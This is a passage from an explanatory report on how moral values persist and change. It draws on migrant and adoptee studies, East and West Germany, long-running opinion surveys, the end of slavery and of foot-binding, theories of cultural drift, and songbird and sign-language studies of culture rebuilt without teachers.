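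Bertoli and colleagues could not link 47% of people born in the United States to a specific foreign country using the ancestry they reported. Someone whose great-grandparents came from Naples may not know it, or may think of herself as just American. Those who still call themselves Italian are probably more attached to Italian customs, and only they enter the sample. Groups also arrived at different times. If the most recent arrivals come from the countries whose norms differ most from American ones, those norms will look durable only because they have had less time to fade.

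Bertoli and colleagues re-examined a 2006 article on fertility by Fernández and Fogli and found that the link with the ancestral country held for the children and grandchildren of immigrants but was considerably weaker from the fourth generation onward, who made up most of the sample. They also revisited the theory that people keep their ancestors' customs longer if those ancestors lived in a stable climate, where old knowledge stayed useful. Part of the evidence was that some groups in the United States still spoke their ancestral language at home, but this result depended heavily on Spanish speakers, many of whose families had arrived recently. Bertoli and colleagues don't reject either finding, and other evidence supports the climate theory. But inherited norms about family size seem to last for two or three generations after migration and then weaken, as you would expect if people keep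 learning from those around them.

### Two generations in East London

Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain (2016), in *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?*, measured this kind of change directly by giving the same booklet of questions and tasks to 286 people in East London. Of these, 108 had grown up in Bangladesh and moved to Britain after the age of 14, 79 had grown up in Britain with Bangladeshi parents, and 99 were residents whose parents had also grown up in Britain. Four measures differed reliably between the first and third groups. The final column shows how far the immigrants' children had moved from the first group's average towards the third group's.

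| Measure (scale of 1 to 7) | Grew up in Bangladesh | Children of immigrants | Other residents | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining actions by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 | 61% |
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 43% |
| Explaining actions by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 37% |
| Closeness to the most important person in one's life | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 | 12% |

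(The figures for closeness come from Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain's *Correction* (2018), because the original article had swapped two of them.)

Collectivism is the nearest of these to a value. People who score high on it agree, for example, that parents and children must stay together as much as possible. It is also the only measure on which the two Bangladeshi groups differed reliably, so their order on the other three could be due to chance. Individualism, which the booklet measured separately, differed little between the groups, and the immigrants scored slightly *higher* than the other residents. The groups did not differ in how highly people rated themselves, how they sorted objects or how they drew a landscape.

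Mesoudi and colleagues concluded that people learn collectivism partly from their families and partly from the wider society. Collectivism was higher among people who were more religious and saw more of their relatives. Individualism was associated with exposure to British media and other influences from outside the family, and parents seemed to have no effect on it. If so, individualism should be able to spread faster, which might explain why it has increased in Japan while collectivism has persisted there. But someone who already values family will probably visit her relatives more often, so these correlations don't establish where people learned their values.

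The change between generations can't be genetic, but the remaining gap could be, at least in principle. Mesoudi and colleagues say that the in-between scores are evidence against a direct genetic explanation. That is right for an explanation of the whole difference, but parents could have passed on the remaining 57% of the gap in collectivism through either genes or upbringing. Data from a third generation would help distinguish the two. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, about 32% of it would be left among the grandchildren and 19% among the great-grandchildren. A fixed genetic difference wouldn't allow that unless the groups intermarried.

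The questionnaire itself may have created some of the differences. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and the immigrants did score higher on both collectivism and individualism. However, they agreed less than other residents with explanations based on character, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain all the differences. People who belong to two cultures can also switch between them, so a student might answer differently at her university than at her grandmother's house. The researchers did not compare parents with their own children. They also did not measure values in Bangladesh, and the immigrants may never have been typical of the people they left.

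*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* uses computer simulations to explore when newcomers who copy the local majority would keep neighbouring societies culturally distinct despite constant migration.

### Two Germanies

A new border divided Germany from 1945 to 1990. East Germans lived under communism, with heavy state intervention, while West Germans lived in a market economy. The two populations shared a language and a long history, and 45 years is far too short for their genes to have diverged much.

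Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived longest under communism, which makes it harder to attribute to an earlier contrast between the two regions. Their 2005 working paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, reports that the difference remained after they controlled for economic incentives. They also found that the two sides were converging, and estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years.

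That estimate relied on a change over only five years. A large survey of German households asked in 1997 and 2002 whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say the state should be mainly responsible. By 2002, the gap had shrunk by 3.6 to 6.5 points. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, convergence had slowed sharply. On support for the sick, the gap had closed by only another 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to close completely. On support for the unemployed, the same calculation had the gap closing in about 2025. Such projections are unreliable, but they show that it was unsafe to assume the change of the first five years would continue at the same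 pace.

The same survey followed 2,327 people through all three rounds, and their views showed no reliable convergence after 2002. Most of the later change came from younger people replacing older ones. Some of the convergence came from growing support for the state on the western side.

People in the East had practical reasons to want a generous state, since unemployment was higher there. Accounting for regional unemployment reduces the estimated East-West difference in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third. The survey also first asked these questions seven years after reunification, after many East Germans had seen factories close and neighbours lose their jobs. They may have learned some of their distrust of markets in the 1990s rather than under communism. The two populations also weren't identical in 1945, and many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who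 left may have been the ones who liked state control least.

The best evidence of transmission comes from Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism. Among nearly 900 of them, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and old people. The difference on the other three questions was too small to be reliable. If local jobs and wages were responsible, being born in an eastern state should also have mattered, but it had no detectable effect after accounting for the parents' origin. The parents' answers also predicted their children's. Genes may partly explain why a particular mother and daughter are alike, but they are unlikely to explain a difference between the children of East and West Germans.

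### Children adopted abroad

International adoption comes closest to the ideal experiment. A baby who moves from Korea to Sweden has Korean ancestry, but her parents, teachers and friends are nearly all Swedish. International adoption once involved more than 30,000 children a year and more than 100 countries, so researchers have had many adoptees to survey. Yet good studies of adoptees' values are scarce. No large study has compared adoptees with people in both their birth and adoptive countries using the same questions.

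Such a comparison would have its own problems. Some children are several years old when they move and may already have learned a good deal of their birth country's culture. Parents who give up a child or adopt one from abroad are not typical of their countries. Strangers may treat adoptees who look different from their parents as foreigners. Some adoptive families also deliberately teach their children about their country of birth.

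Ordinary adoption studies can't show how much a country's culture shapes values, because they mostly compare homes within one country. A girl born in Lahore and adopted as a baby by a Swedish couple might turn out no more like her adoptive parents than like their neighbours, yet still hold typically Swedish views on marrying a cousin. The evidence on migrants suggests this would happen, but nobody seems to have surveyed enough adoptees to be sure.

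## Moral change within decades and centuries

The values around a person can change greatly within a lifetime. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), 4% of American adults approved of marriages between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. If human drives stayed the same over those 63 years, they can't by themselves determine what people think of such marriages. Perhaps Americans learned the new view from one another, or perhaps anyone with human drives would have come to it once circumstances changed.

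### Long survey series

Pollsters have asked Americans some moral questions for decades. Gallup (2026) has asked about same-sex marriage since 1996, and YouGov recently repeated a 1936 question about wives who work although their husbands could support them. The other figures below come from the General Social Survey's *homosex* and *fefam* questions. They are shares of the people who answered, not weighted to correct the sample.

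| What Americans said | Early | Later | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They approve of marriages between Black and white people | 4% (1958) | 20% (1968) | 94% (2021) | Gallup |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | 11% (1973) | 13% (1990) | 61% (2022) | General Social Survey |
| The law should recognise same-sex marriages | 27% (1996) | 71% (2023) | 65% (2026) | Gallup |
| They approve of a wife working even if her husband can support her | 18% (1936) | 86% (1993) | 88% (2025) | YouGov |
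| They disagree that men should achieve outside the home and women look after it | 34% (1977) | 80% (2021) | 70% (2024) | General Social Survey |

Change was often uneven. Views on same-sex relations hardly moved for 17 years, then shifted by 48 points in the next 32. Some trends have also partly reversed. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that most of the recent fall in support is among Republicans, 37% of whom now want the law to recognise these marriages, compared with 87% of Democrats. The reversal in views on women's roles is harder to interpret because the General Social Survey began taking many of its answers online in 2021. But IPS Journal reports a similar turn in another survey, where the share of Republican men who wanted women to return to their traditional roles rose from 28% in May 2022 to 48% in November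 2024, while Democrats' views changed little.

The British have become more permissive about some moral questions but not all. *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) reports that the share who thought same-sex relations were not wrong at all rose from 17% in 1983 to 67% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who thought it was always wrong for a married person to have an affair barely changed, from 58% to 57%. Views on transgender people became less permissive, with the share who thought people should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate falling from 53% in 2019 to 30% in 2022.

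Similar changes took place in many other countries. Between 1984 and 2022, the share of people who said homosexuality was rarely or never justifiable fell from 75% to 28% in the United States and from 34% to 6% in the Netherlands, according to Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States*. Good Authority finds that most countries with long records have become more accepting, several faster than the United States. Gallup's *Majority Worldwide Now Say Their Area Is Good for Gay People* reports that 52% said so in 2022, up from 21% when Gallup first asked about 15 years earlier. Because countries changed at such different speeds, the gaps between many of them grew, as the World Values Survey showed.

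### Changed minds and new generations

A country's average opinion can change because people change their minds, or because old people die and young people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement.

Gallup's figures on interracial marriage allow a rough separation of the two. Among Americans aged 50 and over, approval rose from 27% in 1991 to 91% in 2021. Everyone in the 2021 group had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among the youngest adults and lower among the rest. If none of them had changed their minds, approval in 2021 could hardly have been above 64%. Cohort replacement therefore explains at most 37 points of the 64-point rise, and at least 27 points must come mainly from people who changed their minds as adults. (Some may have learned only what not to tell an interviewer, but that too is a response to a new norm.)

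Change can also be too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause. Rosenfeld, a sociologist at Stanford, found that American support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 percentage points a year in data up to 2016. People spend roughly 60 years as adults, so deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace about one adult in 60 each year. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who turned 18 supported it, support would have risen by only about 1.7 points a year. The actual generations differed far less than that, so many people must have changed their minds.

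On most subjects, adults seem much less likely to change their minds for good. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, about two years apart. Someone who gives a new answer in the second interview because she has really changed her mind should give it again in the third. If the new answer was a slip or a passing mood, she is about as likely to return to her old answer as to repeat the new one. For example, 2,259 people said in all three interviews whether the law should allow abortion after rape, and 257 of them switched between the first two. By chance alone, about 129 of these would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, with a lasting change of mind.

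About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then used a different statistical method and analysed each round of interviews separately. In 71% of the 536 cases, the answers fitted a model in which people have settled views and their answers vary only temporarily around them. A model with lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

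Gay rights were the most striking exception. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the issue's prominence in politics at the time. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a lot in those years, but mostly through cohort replacement. In Britain, Clery found that each generation largely kept its view on whether people who want children ought to marry, and the national average moved as younger generations replaced older ones. From the 1990s, however, every generation became more accepting of same-sex relations. The Society Pages attributes most of the change in American views on women's roles since 2000 to cohort replacement.

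The General Social Survey followed each person for only about four years, so it could have missed slow change. If 1% of people changed their minds permanently every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move 20 points in 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer surveys that people do change after major life transitions. Still, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* says researchers generally agree that lasting change in adulthood is mostly rare.

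Cohort replacement can change a country's values only if young people grow up to disagree with their parents. So although it relies on views that people form early, some of those views must come from outside the family.

### Why genes can't be the cause

People who change their minds keep their genes, so genetic change can't explain what happened to the Americans over 50. In principle, it could explain why a new generation differs from the old one. Animal breeders have a formula for how fast this can happen, known as the breeder's equation:

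R = h²S.

R is the response, how far a trait's average moves in one generation. S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of those who become parents (counting each parent once per child) and the average of their whole generation. The term h² is the heritability, or more exactly the part of it that parents reliably pass on to their children. If a farmer breeds only from cows that give 10 litres more milk than the herd's average, and h² is 0.3, the next generation should give 3 litres more.

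Suppose a moral attitude has a heritability of 0.4, about what twin studies find for political ideology, and its average moves by one standard deviation in a generation. Then

S = R / h² = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

The parents would have to average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the trait follows a bell curve, that is the average of the top 1.6% of people. If only those people had children, each mother would need to have about 125 children to keep the population from shrinking.

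The actual changes were sometimes faster than this. If acceptance of same-sex relations lies on a bell-shaped scale, and everyone above a fixed point answers "not wrong at all", then a rise from 13% to 61% means that the average moved by about 1.4 standard deviations. This took 32 years, not much more than one generation. For selection to produce this shift in one generation, the parents would have had to average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, which means that only roughly the most accepting person in every 1,600 would have had children. Selection probably favored lower acceptance, because religious Americans tend to have more children than secular ones and to be less accepting of same-sex relations.

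Gallup found that approval of interracial marriage rose from 17% in 1968 to 93% in 2021 among white Americans alone, so the rise wasn't simply due to immigration, which can change a population's genes faster than births can. Genes may well have influenced which white Americans changed their minds first. As with the two imaginary societies in the section on twins, an attitude can be highly heritable among people of one generation even if the average changed for reasons unrelated to genes.

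### Old drives in new circumstances

This doesn't show that culture caused the change. The contraceptive pill, the washing machine and the growth of office jobs made it easier for married women to work. A couple who came to rely on two wages might have approved of working wives without anyone persuading them. People's moral judgments can also change because their factual beliefs do. A mother who no longer thinks homosexuality is a disease may accept her son's boyfriend while valuing health and family as much as before. Most such beliefs come from other people, so they count as culture in this report. The effects of wealth and machines are closer to the "evoked culture" described earlier.

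The economist Robin Hanson offers an ambitious theory of this type in *Morally Full Of Ourselves*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suggests that evolution gave people a rough way to judge their status, by how much they have in absolute terms. Almost everyone in a rich country now lives better than an ancient lord and so, on this theory, feels and acts like one. In the past, ordinary people enforced morals among those they knew and left wider questions to kings and priests. Now everyone has views on the conduct of strangers, and Hanson thinks this helps to explain both moral activism and the widening circle of people and animals that others care about. One reader proposed a simpler explanation, which also relies on unchanged drives, that people with enough food and shelter have only sex and status left to compete for.

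Growing wealth probably does explain part of the change in women's roles. It fits the other changes less well. Americans became richer between 1973 and 1990, but their views on same-sex relations barely moved. The British became richer and no more tolerant of affairs. Since 2022, Republicans have turned against same-sex marriage while Democrats, who live in the same economy and use the same phones, have not. That looks like people taking their views from their own side. (Gallup interviews different people each year, though, so part of the fall could come from people switching parties.)

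The timing of changes in opinion also gives clues to their causes. Clery notes that British acceptance of same-sex relations dipped in the 1980s, when AIDS arrived and a law against "promoting" homosexuality was passed, and rose markedly around 2013, when Parliament legalised same-sex marriage. Acceptance of sex before marriage showed neither the dip nor the marked rise. Fear of the disease may account for some of the dip, but not for the later rise. A law can also follow opinion instead of leading it. Gallup found that acceptance rose most in the countries that legalised same-sex marriage, but not always soon afterwards, and says cause and effect are difficult to untangle.

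### Predicting which opinions win

Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) think the direction of moral change can be predicted, which would be impossible if it depended only on fashion. Their theory starts from the fact that people disagree about which kinds of moral argument count. Liberals mainly care whether something is harmful or unfair, while conservatives also care about authority, loyalty and purity. An argument about harm or fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while an argument about purity persuades mostly conservatives. Over time, the position with the better arguments from harm and fairness should gain ground among both groups, and it should gain faster the bigger its advantage.

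A small advantage in persuasion adds up over time. Suppose that each year arguments win over 4% of the opponents of some practice, while 2% of its supporters go the other way. Support levels off at two-thirds of the population, because 2% of two-thirds equals 4% of one-third. It moves toward that level whether it began at 5% or 95%, and the remaining gap halves about every 11 years.

The theory accurately predicted changes in 44 years of American polls, on 74 issues by Stockholm University's count. According to the university's summary, opinion on same-sex marriage moved quickly because the case for it rests on fairness and the case against it mostly on authority and purity. Opinion on assisted dying and pornography has moved slowly because both sides have strong arguments from harm or fairness. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extends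 the theory to 94 societies and adds arguments from liberty to those from harm and fairness.

An experiment supports the mechanism. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. Arguments from care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. However, reading an argument in an experiment is different from living with it for years, and the interviews that Kiley and Vaisey analysed suggest that few adults permanently change their minds. Perhaps the arguments work mainly on people young enough to still be forming their views.

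The recent reversals are harder for the theory to explain. If the balance of arguments about same-sex marriage is the same as in 2022, support should not have fallen. Support may recover, or party loyalty may sometimes outweigh the arguments. The theory also does not explain what people count as harm or whom they count as a victim. Slave owners, for example, complained that it was unfair to take their property without paying for it, and legislators agreed.

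If the theory is right, culture has to supply less information. Someone who knew that all humans respond to harm and unfairness could predict roughly where a long, open debate would end without being told the result. But they would still need to know which arguments people had thought of and whether the society allowed the debate.

### The abolition of slavery

Opinion polls go back less than a century, and they cover a single history in which societies constantly influenced one another. The abolition of slavery has a longer record, which helps in asking whether a moral change was bound to happen. Slavery existed on every inhabited continent, and in 1700 hardly anyone with political power wanted to end it. In 1787 a dozen men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the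 empire and pay the owners £20 million in compensation. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Mauritania was the last country to do so, in 1981, though slavery persists illegally in many places.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery because it had stopped being profitable as the Caribbean plantations declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and the plantations still growing when Parliament abolished it, so abolition was closer to economic suicide. He gave more weight to a mass movement in which nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792 alone.

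Drescher also compared Britain with the Netherlands. The Dutch had a rich commercial economy, a free press by the standards of the time and a largely Protestant population, but they never had a mass movement against slavery, which remained legal in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Commerce and Protestantism alone therefore do not explain why the British signed petitions against slavery.

Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) tries to explain why the British abolitionist movement began when it did. Many people in Britain had already expressed disgust at slavery, but they had not organised against it. During the quarrel with the American colonies, the British mocked colonists who demanded liberty while holding slaves, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves over. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the nation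 was virtuous after all. Evangelicals and Quakers had their own reasons to take up the cause, including a wish to make religion matter more in public life. Brown thinks the movement depended on this combination of events and might easily never have happened.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown and emphasises how much depended on a few unusual Quakers, such as Benjamin Lay. At a 1738 meeting of Quakers, some of whom owned slaves, Lay ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, so that the book seemed to bleed. Quakers eventually forbade one another to own slaves and then campaigned against slavery elsewhere. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that a world with today's technology could still have had legal slavery.

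Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and values their souls equally, helped end slavery. They say it would be "ahistorical to deny" this. They suggest that the belief may have spread because it gave Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. They would like to think that people could have come to value everyone equally without first believing in equal souls, but they see little sign in history that this happened. They also say that nobody yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two after it loses the religion.

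Christian universalism can't have been enough by itself to bring about abolition, because most Christians accepted slavery for some 17 centuries and many slave owners quoted the Bible to defend it. Whether it was necessary is harder to say. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began a revolt that ended slavery there and founded Haiti. They didn't need a theory of equal souls to want their freedom, but wanting to be free is different from thinking that nobody should be a slave, and people who escaped slavery in other times and places sometimes took slaves of their own. The revolt also drew on the ideals of the French Revolution, so it isn't an independent test of whether abolition required Christian universalism.

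Historians who call abolition an accident may also mean different things. Suppose that in any given decade there was a 5% chance that a successful movement against slavery would begin somewhere. A historian studying the decade when one did begin would find a string of coincidences and rightly say that it could easily have failed. Yet the chance of at least one such movement in 300 years would be 79%. Luck would then have mostly determined when and where the movement began. However, if no movement had begun in the 1780s, a later one might have become less likely as slave owners grew richer and better armed. The 5% is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure with only one history to study.

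If abolition had come later, people would have held different values in the meantime. Even if human drives tend to lead to abolition, knowing that would not be enough to work out the values of 1900. One would also need to know when abolition happened.

### The end of foot-binding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families broke and bound their young daughters' feet to keep them tiny, which caused great pain and often left the women barely able to walk. Then most families stopped within about a generation. Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), cites figures from Ding county, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where 94% of girls had bound feet in 1899 and practically none did in 1919.

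Mackie explains foot-binding as a convention that trapped nearly everyone. Families believed that a girl with natural feet couldn't make a respectable marriage. Suppose parents value a good marriage for their daughter at 10 points and the injury to her feet at −4. If every other family insists on bound feet, parents who bind get 10 − 4 = 6, and parents who don't get 0. If other families accept natural feet, parents who don't bind get 10, and parents who bind still get 6. Everyone would be better off if all families stopped, but a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's chance of a good marriage.

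From the 1870s, reformers found a way out by setting up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the example, leaving a girl's feet unbound becomes the better choice once more than 60% of possible husbands' families will accept her, since 60% of 10 is 6. A few hundred families who make the promise together can pass that point among themselves long before the rest of the country does. As more families join, joining becomes safer for the next one, so the change speeds up.

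Parents may have loved their daughters and wanted them to marry well both before and after footbinding ended. If so, a rule that had shaped the lives of millions of women changed completely even though parents' main concerns barely did. The choice between bound and natural feet is one bit of information, and human nature allowed either.

In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue instead that bound feet kept girls sitting at home, where they spun thread and made cloth for the family to use or sell. When cheap factory cloth made this work worthless, parents lost a reason to bind. If so, foot-binding ended partly because of new technology. Both explanations could be right, since a weaker economic motive would make the convention easier to abandon. But neither making cloth nor marriage in general required foot-binding. Hakka and Manchu women mostly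 did not bind their feet, and women in other countries spun thread without binding theirs.

### Runaway status competition

Families escaped foot-binding because few of them wanted it for its own sake. The computer engineer Wei Dai worries about cases where people come to want the extreme. He thinks human morality is by default a competition for status. By some accident of history, people in a society start to compete over one aspect of what humans value. To stand out, each has to go a little further than the last, and they feel they are making moral progress even as the value reaches an extreme that would look absurd to an outsider.

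His example is respect for parents in China, which became more and more demanding until people praised as a model someone who had cut off a piece of his own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. The study of 60 societies suggested that almost every society values respect for parents, so only the extreme form needed special explanation. The theory fits well with Byrnes's Approval Reward, since a drive for the admiration of others doesn't limit what they may admire. Wei Dai also suspects that the careful, sceptical sort of philosophy that might notice such excesses is itself a historical accident, and that most of the world has never valued it much.

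A participant in the same discussion objected that people caught up in extreme moralities are usually in conflict with themselves, and that fear keeps the conflict hidden. A dictator who forces people to cheer at parades can't conclude from the cheering that the country is united. On this view, less coercion would mean less runaway. Wei Dai answered that many people go along wholeheartedly because they think they are being good. Each description is probably true of some people, and both kinds may live in the same village.

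Authorities can also restrain runaway competition. In 1394, after a man killed his small son to fulfil a vow he had made for his mother's recovery, the first Ming emperor had him beaten and told officials to stop honouring such acts. The theory is also difficult to test, because it doesn't predict which value people will compete over or how extreme the competition will become. Strimling's results count somewhat against it, since American opinion moved in a direction that researchers could predict from the arguments. But Wei Dai could reply that harm and fairness happen to be the values that people in modern societies compete over.

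### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks something has gone wrong with moral change in general. In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes culture as a form of natural selection. Groups inherit customs, the customs vary, and groups with better customs tend to grow or find imitators. He pictures each culture as a point on a map with thousands of dimensions, where cultures can thrive in only one region. That region moves as technology changes, and the points drift at random. Some points will stay inside the region only if there are many points, they don't drift too much, the region doesn't move too fast, and points outside it die out quickly.

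In his view, the world of 1700 met these conditions. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of perhaps a thousand people, who tried to do things as their parents had. War, famine and disease soon hurt a village that adopted a harmful custom. Since then, governments have merged the villages into a hundred or two hundred nations, whose elites now think much alike. Wealth and peace let even badly run cultures survive. The world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now doubles in less than 20. Activists also change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

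Having more separate cultures makes it less likely that all of them will fail. If a culture has a 10% chance of drifting into disaster in a century, so does a world with only one culture. With ten independent cultures, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. Hanson's argument is about rules that people can't easily vary by themselves, such as norms about marriage or schooling. Technology still improves quickly because anyone can try out a new phone.

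Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which he traces to half a dozen cultural trends. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, until the descendants of closed groups with many children, such as the Amish, build a new civilisation. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but finds his forecast of collapse much less convincing. The forecast relies on economic models in which innovation depends on the number of people. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson grants that cheap human-level AI could also keep innovation going, but he doubts that it will arrive in time. Nothing Human considers this quite pessimistic given recent progress in AI.

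The idea of a single world culture is also hard to reconcile with the surveys in which countries' values moved apart after 1981. Hanson could answer that he means elites, whom ordinary surveys hardly reach, and that countries can differ in their views on divorce while all having the same kind of schools.

A deeper objection is that customs that help a culture survive may not be good for its people. Hanson says he has lost his trust in the culture he loves because it is no longer subject to selection. But foot-binding lasted about a thousand years in the kind of village cultures he describes, and slavery lasted much longer.

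## Whether isolated groups would recreate the same culture

If a few hundred babies grew up on an island with enough food and one another's company, but no adults to teach them a language, a religion or any rules, their descendants might hold much the same values as everyone else after several generations. In that case, culture would add little to what drives and circumstances already determine. Or the descendants might hold values that no society has held before. Herodotus wrote that the pharaoh Psammetichus kept children away from all speech to find out which language came naturally, and according to legend a king of Scotland did the same and found that the children spoke Hebrew. Researchers today instead study songbirds, deaf children, chains of volunteers and shipwrecked sailors.

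### Finches without a teacher

Young male zebra finches learn their song by imitating adult males. A male who has never heard one sing still develops a song, but an odd one, with noisy notes, stuttered or drawn-out syllables and an irregular rhythm. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) housed each of 13 young males in a soundproof chamber with a male who had never heard song as his only tutor. The pupils typically copied all of their tutor's syllables and invented none, but most of their songs were more normal than their tutor's. They reproduced syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds almost exactly but shortened the longer ones. One pupil cut a syllable from 367 milliseconds to 243. If one syllable dominated a tutor's song, his pupil reduced it to 20–30% of the total.

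Some of the pupils then taught other young birds, who taught others in turn, for up to five generations. The table shows what share of the average difference between isolates and normal birds had disappeared.

| Aspect of song | First pupils | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of the notes | 59% | 75% |
| Length of steady sounds | 57% | 77% |
| Rhythm | 31% | 44% |

Most of the change came in the first generation, and rhythm was still less than halfway to normal at the end. Only the sound of the notes was no longer reliably different from normal, but the later generations included just eight birds, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Fehér and colleagues also let a male raised in isolation found a colony with three females. His descendants' songs moved towards the normal type too, and there the rhythm recovered most.

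Zebra finches do not copy songs very accurately. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* cites an aviary study in which 12% of the elements in a song came from no identifiable tutor, and laboratory studies in which around 50% did. The isolates' pupils mostly erred in the same direction, towards normal song, and a bias like that limits drift. If the errors were random, songs would move further from the original with every generation, like Hanson's drifting cultures.

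The birds recovered the general form of zebra finch song, but no particular song. Each normal male sings his own version, and populations have dialects. *Machine learning reveals cryptic dialects that explain mate choice in a songbird* (2022) describes finches that learned their songs from foster fathers of another population and passed them on to their own young. The young tended to pair with birds whose foster grandparents came from the same population as their own foster grandparents, although all the available mates had similar ancestry.

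A lost dialect may not come back on its own. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026) reports that in the zoo population of the regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, only two males, both from the wild, sang the song typical of the Blue Mountains. The zoo-bred males had not reinvented it. In the first year of tutoring, no young bird learned it from recordings or a live tutor. After changes to the method, 32 males sang it, or 42% of those in the zoos.

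### A new language in Managua

*Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* compares the finches with humans, who are also biased toward correcting unnatural input when they imitate it. The nearest human parallel to the refrigerator colony is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another. Most grew up in hearing families and used homesign, gestures a deaf child improvises with relatives. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* reports that a school in Managua had 25 deaf students in 1974, and that by 1983 it and a new vocational school had more than 400. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, but according to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025), the children converged on shared signs in places like the school bus and the playground. Younger children then learned from older ones and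 made the language more systematic.

Some of what these signers created resembles other languages. To describe a ball rolling down a hill, people who gesture usually show the rolling and the descent in a single movement. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that deaf homesigners in Turkey did this for about half of such events and showed only the path for another third. Younger Nicaraguan signers often make one sign for the rolling and another for the descent, as children do when they learn an established sign language. Signers also need to show who is doing what. If a signer acts out walking and then eating, viewers may think that the same person did both. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* describes a transition from naming the characters to placing them at different points in space, a method that established sign languages also use.

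Other features could easily have been different. Sign languages that arise separately have different signs for many of the same things, and human nature doesn't determine which sign a group of children will settle on. The children also had more to build on than an isolated finch does, and some features may have come from the hearing people around them. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) looked for the origins of the facial expressions that accompany questions by comparing 34 signers from three successive age groups with 16 hearing Spanish speakers.

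The deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language did not have to create a morality from scratch, because they had eaten with Nicaraguan families for years and seen who got scolded and for what. Their language is good evidence that people can quickly create a grammar, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they would create rules about property or marriage.

Research on deaf adults who know only homesign suggests that the first islanders would not understand that someone can believe something false. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* argues that, without language, a lifetime of watching other people isn't enough to learn this. Anyone who didn't understand it could hardly excuse a man who took the wrong bag because he thought it was his. The islanders might therefore be unable to make some moral distinctions until they had a language.

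### Chains of learners

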